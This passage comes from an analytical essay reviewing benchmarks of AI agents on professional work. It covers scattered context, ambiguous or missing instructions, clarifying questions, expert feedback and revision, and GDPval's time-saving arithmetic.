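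Artificial Analysis also worked out the smallest set of files a model must read to pass each check. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that required only the prompt and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Weaker models' pass rates fell more as the number of files rose. Scattered context therefore seems to make the work harder. But even the strongest group failed about 45% of the checks that required only the prompt, so finding the right files would not have been enough to fix most of these deliverables.

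Checks that involve five files may also require harder reasoning, so the 15-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of searching. A paired test, in which the model gets the same five files in its prompt, would separate the two effects.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 later led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard, which includes models released in November 2026. It was rated 1811 and Claude Opus 5.5 was rated 1796, but each rating has a margin of error of about ten points, so their order is uncertain. Because these are Elo ratings, they can't show whether the 3% has risen.

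Artificial Analysis keeps the 91 tasks private, which makes them hard for developers to train on but also hard for outsiders to check. It also works with companies whose models it ranks, and in November it launched another benchmark in partnership with Google DeepMind (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The AA-Briefcase launch results show no obvious sign of favouritism, since Google's models did worse than their general ranking would suggest.

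### A deal with 2,000 files in GDPx

In November 2026 SemiAnalysis released a still harder suite, described in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). Kan and colleagues chose eleven fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most money first, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

The finance case is a mock private equity deal. According to Under30CEO, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, much as a junior associate would. Tasks have a default time limit of eight hours. menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* adds that some fields use pass-or-fail grading and others a continuous scale, that the score is an average over three attempts, and that all eleven fields count equally.

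Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%. Because of the mixed grading, this is an average score, not the share of tasks it completed. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* lists Gemini 4 Carbon next at 10.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

These zeros explain little of the low overall score. Claude Opus 5.5 averages only 14.7% over the nine fields other than finance and law. In fields such as chip design, the difficulty of the specialist work may matter more than search. Kan and colleagues also say that safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

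A score of zero in finance doesn't show whether a model failed to find the documents, misread them or built a bad financial model from the right ones. GDPx is therefore good evidence that current models can't handle a long deal of this kind, but weak evidence that the 2,000 files are the reason. AA-Briefcase's comparison by number of files is more informative on that question, despite its limitations. None of these percentages can be compared directly with GDPval's, because the tasks and scoring rules differ.

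The task suppliers have a clear interest in low scores. Tamindir reports that the tasks came from 14 startups that sell training data to AI companies. AI companies buy data for work their models do badly. SemiAnalysis also gains, since it publishes GDPx in a newsletter with paying subscribers.

### What an invented archive cannot contain

The September revision of APEX-Agents shows the limit of this approach. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a banker modelling a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money. The banker has to choose between the median and the mean for certain figures, and normally submits only one. In many teams everyone probably knows which one to use, though nobody has written it down.

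A fair benchmark needs one correct answer that an outsider can reach. Mercor therefore wrote the missing preferences into emails, spreadsheets and documentation, and told the models that these might contain useful information. Bennett and colleagues compare this to a professional who looks through old documents to learn an organisation's conventions. The change is reasonable because people do work that way, but it also turns what may have been tacit knowledge into scattered context.

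Any suite that grades against a single right answer has to do something similar, just as GDPval's reviewers had to send back briefs that relied on office knowledge. A high score on such a suite shows that a model can search, read and combine sources, but not how it would do when the deciding fact was never written down.

Archives can still contain traces of things that nobody stated. A real sales archive might have thirty quotes to the same buyer, and the rejected ones might all include a training charge. An invented archive has fewer such traces. The professionals who acted out the APEX-Agents projects probably brought some of their habits into the files without noticing, which is an advantage over documents that one person makes up, but ten days of acting can't reproduce a relationship of several years.

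Almost none of the context in these tasks is private. All the companies are fictional in 22 of the 33 worlds, and Vidgen and colleagues gave the agents the data a human would use. The tasks therefore hardly test what a model does when it needs a record it isn't allowed to open.

### Assistants that read a company's own records

Optimists about AI could argue that missing context is mostly a problem of access, and that companies are already solving it. Deployed assistants increasingly read a firm's mail, chat and documents. Vidgen and colleagues name Box, Salesforce and Databricks among the companies beginning to deploy agents at scale. An assistant connected to the account manager's mailbox might find the discount email in seconds and could read every past quote to the hospital, which few people would have time to do.

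Some spoken context is becoming searchable too. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent 14.3% of their working time in meetings. If a company transcribes its meetings, an assistant can look up what people said in them. A model in daily use may then have more relevant material than a model in GDPval, so a test that provides a tidy folder of files could understate the model's usefulness.

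Access to workplace communications helps a model only if it searches them. Bennett and colleagues measured how often models did this in APEX-Agents 1.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the communications in 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, even though the instructions mentioned that the information might be there. Searching was associated with a task-level uplift in the pass rate of 24.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 29.7% for Kimi K3. The models chose when to search, so searching may not have caused all of the uplift. In some tasks, a model sorted out the messy communications in one run and didn't look at them in another.

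τ³-Banking, a customer-support test built by the AI software company Sierra and Princeton University, is closer to how companies use assistants. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains that the agent has to resolve problems for simulated bank customers by following procedures documented across hundreds of files. On Mercor's leaderboard in November 2026, the best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, succeeded in 59.8% of cases, with a margin of about eight points. It failed about two times in five even though the procedures were all written down and it could read them. Some of those failures may have come from the conversation with the customer rather than from the documents.

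Both results come from simulations, and it is harder to tell how well an assistant works on a real company's archive. Outside researchers would have to read the company's private mail to judge whether the assistant had found what mattered. The company could check more easily by taking quotes its staff have already finished, giving an assistant the records as they stood beforehand, and having it prepare each quote twice, with and without access to the old mail. Comparing the two versions would show how much the mail helps that assistant, at least with quotes.

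Even an assistant that used the mail perfectly would need the finance department's permission to see the payment record. If there were too few old quotes to show that the buyer dislikes training charges, the assistant could only learn about it by asking the account manager.

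## Unclear goals and the decision to ask

An account manager with all the right files can still prepare the wrong quote if the request is unclear. In an invented variant of GDPval's medical equipment task, a hospital asks for the price of twelve patient monitors. The manufacturer sells a bedside configuration and a more expensive portable one, and the hospital doesn't say which it needs.

### Infer, ask, or state an assumption

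The buyer may know they want the bedside version but have forgotten to write it, in which case one short question would supply the missing detail. An ambiguous instruction is harder to notice. If the buyer asks for "the standard configuration", they could mean the manufacturer's standard package or the one this hospital usually buys, and an account manager who thinks of only one reading won't know to ask. The goal may also be unsettled, perhaps because nobody has worked out whether patients on the new ward will move around while monitored. The buyer then can't yet answer "bedside or portable?", and the account manager would have to help them choose, for example by asking how the ward will operate or by pricing both versions.

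In each case the account manager can infer what the buyer wants, ask, or proceed on an assumption and state it in the quote. Inferring is quick but may produce a quote for the wrong product. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, lists three drawbacks of asking: a question interrupts someone, it holds up the work until the answer arrives, and too many questions make the user trust the worker less.

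Asking is better than guessing when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *a*, where *p* is the probability that the account manager's guess is right, *L* is the number of hours lost to a wrong quote, and *a* is the number of hours it takes to ask. With made-up figures of *p* = 0.8, *L* = 5 and *a* = 0.5, guessing loses an hour on average, while asking takes half an hour. If *p* rises to 0.95, guessing loses only a quarter of an hour on average, so asking isn't worth it.

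Stating the assumption in a note can lose less time than asking or guessing silently. If the buyer always reads the note and a correction takes one hour, the expected loss at *p* = 0.8 is 0.2 hours. If the buyer overlooks the note half the time, and an overlooked error loses the full five hours, the expected loss rises to 0.6 hours and asking is better again. The formula doesn't work for an unsettled goal, because *p* is the chance of guessing right and there is no right guess.

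In a one-shot test like GDPval, a model can only infer, or infer and say so.

### GDPval with shorter briefs

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-5 on shortened versions of GDPval's prompts. These left out things like where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and how to format the deliverable in detail. They averaged 42% of the original length, measured in tokens. Human experts graded the results. GPT-5 performed worse than it did with the full prompts, and the researchers say it struggled in particular to figure out the context.

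The paper shows the size of the drop only in a chart. The experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates don't match the paper's main results.

The description of the experiment doesn't mention any new human work based on the short prompts. If the experts worked from the full briefs, GPT-5's output was compared with the work of people who had more instructions. A professional given the short prompt might also have picked the wrong format or missed a table. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 relied on the detailed instructions, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 relied on them more than a person would.

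The cuts also seem to have removed more detail about how to do the work than about what the client wanted. A comparable cut to the quote request would remove the preferred layout and the name of the relevant tab in the price sheet, but keep the configuration. Leaving out the configuration might lower scores further, or might not if the files made the choice obvious.

### Do the 89% ratings answer the criticism?

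The experts rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well-specified by real-world standards and 8% as underspecified, and their ratings of the full set were almost the same. In both sets, they rated only 2% to 3% of the tasks as overspecified. This figure supports OpenAI's case most, because the experts should have rated many more tasks as overspecified if GDPval's briefs were far more thorough than real ones.

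The ratings also weaken the shortened-brief experiment as evidence about ordinary work. If the original prompts are about as detailed as real requests, then prompts less than half as long are vaguer than most real requests. A critic who uses the experiment against GDPval has to show that many real requests are closer in detail to the short prompts.

However, the experts rated only tasks that had already passed GDPval's review. If someone had submitted the request for twelve monitors without a configuration, a reviewer should have sent it back, and the experts would have seen only the corrected version. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how many requests were unclear when a client or manager first made them.

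A better check would be to have the same experts rate unedited requests from real inboxes. If they also rated 89% of these well-specified, most of the criticism would fail. Even then, an account manager who receives ten requests a week, 8% of them underspecified, would get an unclear one most weeks, and a single wrong configuration could cost more than several correct quotes save.

### Deleting details in LHAW

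LHAW, which Scale AI released in February 2026, is a more controlled test than OpenAI's because it tests models on the same tasks with full prompts, with shortened prompts, and with shortened prompts plus a chance to ask questions. Pu and colleagues started with tasks that models already did reasonably well, so that failures on the shortened prompts would mostly reflect the missing information. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas, which tests software tool use; SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair; and TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm.

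Gemini 3 Flash read each prompt and marked pieces of information that the researchers could remove. It scored each piece for criticality (how badly the task would fail without it) and guessability (how easily an agent could recover it), then ranked the pieces by priority, defined as criticality × (1 − guessability). The exact name of an output file has a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0, so its priority is 1. An equally critical input file that the agent could find by listing a folder has a guessability of 0.5, so its priority is 0.5.

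The researchers then deleted one or two pieces. One payroll prompt originally included an instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version still includes the names of both files and the request for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column, but omits the instruction to calculate anything.

Next, they ran agents on the shortened prompts to see which deletions mattered. They called a variant outcome-critical if the agents always failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably inferred what was missing. They dropped variants that had become valid new tasks, such as when a request for users aged 18 to 34 became a request for all users. The final set has 285 variants.

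In half of the experiment, the agent could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original prompt and answered only questions about the deleted pieces. The table gives results for the 100 MCP-Atlas variants. Each model made three attempts at each task, and a task counts as a success if at least one passed.

| Model | Full prompt | Shortened, no questions | Shortened, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
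|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% or 77% (the paper gives both) | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The scores of 100% arise because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could all solve. They also chose the mix of variants, half of them outcome-critical. On that half, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 14% of the time without questions and 70% with them, while on the benign variants it succeeded 90% of the time without questions. The 53-point fall in the table depends on this mix, so it doesn't estimate how much models lose on a typical unclear request.

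Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which supports the view that GDPval's ban on questions can make models look less useful than they would be with a client to ask. The benefit was much smaller on TheAgentCompany, where average success fell from 66% to 30% and asking raised it only to 37%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the benefit depended on whether the model asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and its score stayed at 79%.

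An AI judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash more often asked too little, in 31% of such attempts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking on MCP-Atlas, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more than twice as much per question.

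Models can also ask fewer questions when the user has less time. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and passed 56.0% of the tasks' checkpoints on average, up from 39.3% without questions. When they told it that a supervisor was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and reached 64.9%. The first 124 questions were associated with a gain of 16.7 points and the additional 142 with only 8.9 more, so a busy executive might well prefer fewer questions and the lower score.

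The simulated user is more helpful than many clients. It replies immediately and can consult the complete original prompt, whereas a real client may take two days to reply or may not answer the question asked. The models also date from late 2025, so newer ones may ask better questions.

### Vague and missing instructions in AM-Bench

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ambiguous instructions with missing ones. It adapts 48 tasks, such as merging data, scheduling meetings and setting file permissions. Each has a full version and six altered versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In the full version of one task, the agent must count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it must produce "a suitable summary" of the file, and in the version with a missing goal, it gets the file's location but no instruction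 about what to produce.

The researchers ran five models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3) in four scaffolds, three times per version, making 20,160 runs in total. An agent could write a question, but nobody replied. A run counts as completed if it produces the originally intended result by the required steps, and as a success if it also obeys the original constraints.

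| Version | Completed | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The low success rate for missing goals doesn't by itself show poor judgment. Nobody could tell from a file's location that the client wants a line count, so an agent that stopped and asked acted sensibly, but the run still counts as incomplete.

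Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of an answer by replacing the result of every run that contained a question with the average for the same task, model and scaffold under the full instructions. Estimated success would have reached 76.5% if every run had included a question. For missing goals it is only 36.6%, because many agents didn't ask. That figure is also generous, since it assumes a complete answer and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

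Agents seem to have been even less likely to ask when the goal was vague than when it was missing, as the estimated gain was 6.6 points compared with 24.1. In the runs the researchers examined of GLM-5.3 in the Codex scaffold, the agent used tools meant for a different goal 73% of the time when the goal was ambiguous, 27% when it was missing, and 5% when the instructions were complete. With a missing goal, it more often failed to take a final action. In the quote example, this is like sending a quote for portable monitors because "standard configuration" could mean that, but sending nothing when the request doesn't name a product.

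LHAW and AM-Bench appear to disagree about whether vague details are worse than missing ones. In a separate LHAW experiment with Gemini 3 Flash on TheAgentCompany tasks, the success rate was 29.6% when the researchers deleted details and 19.2% when they replaced them with vague phrases such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases encourage confident guesses, while a gap is easier to notice. In AM-Bench, success was lower with missing information than with ambiguous information for goals, context and constraints. The results probably differ because AM-Bench's ambiguous versions still contain clues to the intended result, so a guess is sometimes right, whereas "the file" gives little more information than a blank.

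The zero for missing constraints should be read more cautiously. The full version of one scheduling task forbids the agent from opening protected profiles and validation packets. The altered version drops that rule and tells the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful", but the evaluator still fails any run that opens the protected material. A new employee who was given the same instruction and never told the rule would probably have opened it too.

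Agents also used more tokens when they had to infer the answer, averaging about 181,000 with ambiguous context compared with 107,000 with full instructions, perhaps because they had to compare several possible sources. They still succeeded much less often with ambiguous context.

In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full instructions, but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on average across the altered versions. A company that mostly gives rough instructions could therefore pick the wrong model if it relied on GDPval or another test with complete briefs. The scaffold also affected how often agents asked for clarification. When instructions were altered, agents in the NullClaw scaffold asked in 26.6% of runs, while the averages for the other three scaffolds were between 8.5% and 10.7%.

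### Problems the client never raised

A request can be clear and still omit what matters most, because the client doesn't know about it. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) introduces DAYJOB: Tax, a benchmark of 50 tax assignments released in October, with the example of a client, Anna. She moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes.

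Under the usual US rules, up to $250,000 of the gain is tax-free if the owner lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna meets that condition on both dates. But for a sale in September 2027, the five years would start in September 2022, and she lived there for slightly less than two of them. If the sale is delayed past August 2027, she could lose the exemption. Claude Opus included this deadline in all five attempts, and GPT-6 Astra included it in none.

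Asking Anna what she wanted wouldn't have helped, because she had already said. The model had to know the rule, realise that property sales often run late, and decide that the deadline was worth mentioning. In another assignment, a company that services industrial silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log lists crews working in five states. The equivalent for the account manager would be noticing that the hospital's new ward needs wall mounts that nobody ordered.

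The three best pass rates on DAYJOB: Tax were 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 9.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the task's criteria. If Surge AI ran each assignment five times, as it did with Anna's, Sonnet passed 27 of 250 attempts and Opus passed 23, so the order of the three models means little.

The pass rate also doesn't measure how often models overlook problems that the client never raised. The criteria cover calculations and supporting evidence too, and with a median of 30 files per assignment, finding the right document is part of the difficulty. A model could spot every unmentioned problem and still fail on arithmetic. To isolate these oversights, Surge AI could rerun the assignments with an added sentence, such as a request that the adviser list any deadlines. If GPT-6 Astra then found Anna's deadline, it had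 the knowledge but didn't apply it without a prompt.

Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents* describes the company's earlier healthcare benchmark in similar terms, as a test of whether agents can work out what needs doing without exact instructions. Like Mercor, Surge AI benefits from low scores, because it sells training data and the services of experts to AI companies.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) gives some support to the view that this kind of inference becomes the main difficulty as models improve. It covers 150 workplace tasks in a simulated online shop, and even the best models failed about 40% of them. Weaker models had trouble with tool use and planning, while stronger ones failed mostly when a task required them to infer something the instructions didn't state. Surge AI also supplied that environment, so this isn't independent confirmation.

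### Goals the client hasn't settled

The shortened GDPval prompts and LHAW mainly test what happens when details are missing. Pu and colleagues deliberately left out requests with several valid interpretations. Of these tests, only AM-Bench was built to compare ambiguous instructions with missing ones. None of the tests includes a client who hasn't yet decided what they want. Each grades the work against requirements fixed in advance, or against a deliverable made for a particular request. If the original prompt didn't say that the hospital wants portable monitors, for example, LHAW's simulated user couldn't tell the agent so.

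UserBench, an earlier test that Pu and colleagues discuss, comes somewhat closer. Its simulated users start with vague goals and reveal their preferences over several turns, but those preferences may still have been fixed from the start. The hospital buyer has no fixed preference to reveal, and their choice may depend on which options the account manager presents and how.

Often the buyer decides only after seeing a first quote that shows the price difference between the bedside and portable monitors. Grading the conversation that leads to this decision would mean judging whether the decision was good, which might not be clear until the ward had used the monitors for several months. Two good account managers could also lead the same buyer to different but reasonable choices. Benchmark makers understandably avoid unsettled goals for these reasons, but this leaves little evidence about how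 well models handle them.

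## Feedback and repeated drafts

When an account manager's first quote helps a hospital buyer choose between bedside and portable monitors, the manager has to write a second quote to reflect that choice. GDPval grades the first quote as final. When OpenAI launched GDPval, it acknowledged that a one-shot test doesn't capture improvement over several drafts, such as when a lawyer revises a brief after a client's comments or an analyst reworks an analysis after spotting an anomaly.

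A test that ends with the first draft leaves out the client's reaction, which may concern something the account manager thought unimportant. It also leaves out requirements that come up only when the client sees a draft. For example, the buyer might see the total and remember that the hospital needs a director's signature for anything above $50,000. Finally, it leaves out the revision, in which the account manager has to change the monitors without altering the prices and terms that were already right.

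### Checking, retrying and revising

A model can check its own draft and correct any errors it finds. It can also retry from the same brief, so that someone can pick the better version, or revise the draft in response to comments. Comments can add information the model lacks, such as which monitors the hospital wants in a quote. Checking the arithmetic or writing more quotes would not provide that information.

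GDPval's format lets a model check its work and try again. Patwardhan and colleagues used a general prompt to tell GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and look for cut-off or overlapping text before submitting. GPT-5 then inspected its files in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in over half of its PDFs, disappeared, and egregious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by five percentage points. The researchers also tried having GPT-5 write four versions of a deliverable and a GPT-5 judge pick the best.

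Checking helps less when the fault is harder to see. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,000 difficult problems from 11 fields, including maths, law and the humanities. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which has about ten items on average. Models can revise each answer up to four times, either with no guidance or after being told which items they missed.

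| Model | First answer | After revising alone | After revising with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |

The comments came from the same checklist that the grader used. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without saying which items it had missed, it reached 75.8%, so most of its improvement came from learning the grading criteria. Models given only half of the checklist items fixed those but still had trouble with the rest. Few clients can list everything that is wrong with a draft, so the scores in the last column are probably close to the highest that comments could produce on these problems.

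### GDPval's estimate of the time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. The professional gets a draft from the model, reviews it, and uses it if it is good enough. If not, they do the task themselves. Let *H* be the time a professional needs for the task, *R* the time to review a draft, *M* the model's time, and *w* the model's win rate. The expected time is then

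*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

On the 220 public tasks, *H* averages 404 minutes and *R* averages 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals, so *M* is about 4.5 minutes. Its win rate was 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 44 minutes less than working without the model, or 1.12 times as fast.

The professional could also ask for up to *n* fresh drafts before giving up, which takes

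(*M* + *R*)(1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*)/*w* + (1 − *w*)^*n* *H*.

With two attempts, the expected time is about 333 minutes. With unlimited attempts, the formula reduces to (*M* + *R*)/*w*, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as a professional working alone. The 90-fold figure excludes review and rework. GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than a professional if nobody reviews its work, 1.18 times cheaper with one attempt and 1.63 times cheaper with unlimited attempts.

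GPT-5's win rate is now out of date. The first row below gives the paper's result, and the other two are calculated with the same formulas but different win rates.

| Win rate | One attempt | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes, 1.12-fold | 291 minutes, 1.39-fold |
| 60% (arithmetic) | 275 minutes, 1.47-fold | 189 minutes, 2.14-fold |
| 100% (arithmetic) | 114 minutes, 3.56-fold | 114 minutes, 3.56-fold |

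Even a model that always won would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast, because nearly all of the remaining time is review. Trying a model first saves time only if its win rate, *w*, is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is 28% with GPT-5's figures. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so someone who kept asking it for new drafts would take more than twice as long as someone working alone.

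The results also depend on the estimate of human time. Another table in the paper gives a mean completion time of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) for the same 220 tasks. With that figure and the same *M* and *R*, GPT-5's speed-up would be 1.24-fold with one attempt and 1.96-fold with unlimited attempts.

### What the estimate assumes

The formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, even after the professional has commented on a draft, and that serious errors do no extra harm. Patwardhan and colleagues say the formulas penalise the model too much, since a professional would adjust the prompt after a bad draft and become quicker at reviewing. The formulas also penalise the model by treating every loss as work to redo from scratch, although many of GPT-5's losing deliverables were usable.

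But assuming equal chances can also make the model look better than it is, because some tasks are much harder for it than others. If GPT-5.2's 23% average on APEX-Agents had been its chance on every attempt at every task, it would have passed about 88% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, rather than the actual 40%. On a task that the model almost never gets right, another draft usually just gives the professional more work to review.

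Because models fail more often on longer tasks, multiplying the average failure rate by the average human time understates the rework. For example, suppose a model fails 40% of the time on a 100-minute task and 80% of the time on a 700-minute task. The expected rework averages 300 minutes per task, but multiplying the average failure rate of 60% by the average time of 400 minutes gives only 240.

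Serious errors could matter more than any of this in some occupations. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, which would be about 1.8% of all its deliverables. Suppose a reviewer overlooks one in ten of those. If each overlooked error did harm equivalent to about 400 hours of work, that would cancel out the 44 minutes saved per task. A wrong diagnosis could easily do that much harm, but most mistakes in a quote would not.

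### Expert comments on freelance jobs

A one-shot score understates a model's usefulness to someone who can reply with comments when those comments improve its drafts, and overstates it when the model handles them badly. Few professional-task benchmarks test how a model responds to comments, and even those with several turns may not. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* has 1,100 finance and law tasks. About 30% are conversations with several turns, but the turns gradually add context to a question and contain no requests to change a draft.

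The freelance marketplace Upwork tested three AI agents on 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for, such as translating a web page or compiling a list of banks (*UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Highly rated freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked the agents' work against them. A job counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion labelled critical or important. When an agent failed, the reviewer commented on each criterion and the agent usually tried again.

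| Agent's model | Complete at first | Complete after one round of comments | Success rate of second attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Upwork (2025) announced that working with people raised completion rates by "up to 70%". The 70% figure is GPT-5's relative gain, which equals 14 percentage points.

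Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never let the agents retry failed jobs without feedback, so some of the gain may come from having a second chance. *RefineBench* made this comparison, and a second chance alone helped very little, though its problems look more like exam questions than client work. *DeFAb* (2026), a project on scientific reasoning, sets out a cleaner design for future tests. Two groups each make a proposal and revise it once under the same limits, but only one group receives feedback.

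The last column of the table is also relevant to GDPval's time estimate. Each agent succeeded less often on second attempts than on first attempts, even with an expert's comments. The jobs that needed a second attempt were probably harder, so the comments may still have helped. But the lower success rates suggest that GDPval's assumption of equal chances may penalise models less than Patwardhan and colleagues think.

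The agents in UpBench were basic. They had no web access, for instance, which may be why they failed one of Upwork's sample jobs, finding marketing contacts at app companies, both before and after a freelancer's guidance, as People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* points out. The jobs, however, were unusually easy. Upwork chose simple, well-defined jobs, and says such jobs account for less than 6% of the value of work on its platform. Its criteria leave out tone and style, so a real client might still ask for another draft after a job is counted as "complete".

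UpBench gives the agent the criteria from the start. Reviewers can explain why the work failed, but they can't add a requirement that they thought of only on seeing the draft. The benchmark therefore tests how agents correct mistakes, but it provides little evidence of how they cope with a client who changes the request.

Feedback also takes time. People Managing People reports that runs with human guidance took 14.5 minutes, compared with 3.6 without. That probably excludes the reviewers' own time, since eWeek's *Upwork Says AI Works Best With Humans* puts a typical round of review at about 20 minutes. According to Yi and colleagues, feedback is worth paying for when the value of the job exceeds the extra cost divided by the increase in the chance of success. At a hypothetical rate of $30 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $10. With Claude Sonnet 4's gain of 11.5 points, the job would have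 to be worth at least $87. Upwork says 90% of the jobs had budgets between $10 and $200, so at that rate feedback would be worth paying for on only some of them.

### Revisions that damage the draft

Models can also make a requested change but damage another part of the draft. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested five research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. After the first draft, a language model playing the user asked for one item that an expert's rubric required and the draft lacked. The agents fully met more than 90% of these requests, but they lowered the scores of 31% of the rubric items that the draft had already covered, fully or in part. When the request was about format, which shouldn't affect the content, they lowered the scores of 21% of such items.

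At these rates, if a report covers 12 items and the user asks for a thirteenth, the revision adds about 0.9 items on average and does some damage to 3.7 others. An AI judge scored the reports, and some of the apparent damage may come from the judge marking the same content differently the second time. Still, coverage fell overall for four of the five agents. Citations also got worse. When Perplexity's agent was told only to reflect on its report and revise it, 68% of its new reports had no citations.

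By the fourth draft, Perplexity's agent had kept only 66% of the changes the user had requested so far, even though the earlier requests were still in its context. All five agents did better and damaged less of the existing content when they received several requests at once. A client may therefore get a better second draft by sending all their comments in one message.

Some of the damage comes from the way the agents make revisions. When Chen and colleagues gave the revision to a separate model that was good at following instructions, the share of damaged items for OpenAI's agent fell from 30% to 11%, and coverage rose by 5 points instead of falling by 4. But the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 30 points, compared with 22 without the separate model. Several of the agents ran on small or older models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, so the exact rates may not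 apply to current ones.

Stronger models also damage documents over many successive edits. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, using pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original.

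Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 96.8% for similarity to the originals after one such pair and 80.9% after ten. Claude Opus 4.6's scores fell from 94.2% to 73.1%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 94.3% to 71.5%. A test with only one or two edits would have missed most of the damage. Results varied a lot between fields, and 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly.

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out each document again in full, which creates more chances for errors. A model that could change one cell of a spreadsheet should do less harm. But when Laban and colleagues tried a basic set of tools, GPT-5.4's final score was slightly lower, at 68.3%. They caution that their agent was not state-of-the-art.

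Nobody read the documents between edits either, whereas a client or an account manager would probably catch some of the errors. But the errors can appear far from the requested change. If the hospital asks for a later delivery date and the model rewrites the whole quote, the account manager has to check the prices again too, unless the software shows exactly what has changed.

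## Work with colleagues and the handover of results

An account manager with a correct quote for twelve patient monitors may still need several other people before the company can send it. Only the service engineer knows how long installation will take, so the account manager has to ask them. The two may also divide the work with a product specialist, who checks the monitors against the WHO standards. If the hospital wants 10% off, the finance director has to approve it. The account manager wants the order and the finance director wants to protect the margin, so they might negotiate and agree on 10% if the hospital pays within 30 days. Finally, the account manager hands the accepted quote to the order desk, which needs to see which price sheet it uses, who approved the discount and when the offer expires.

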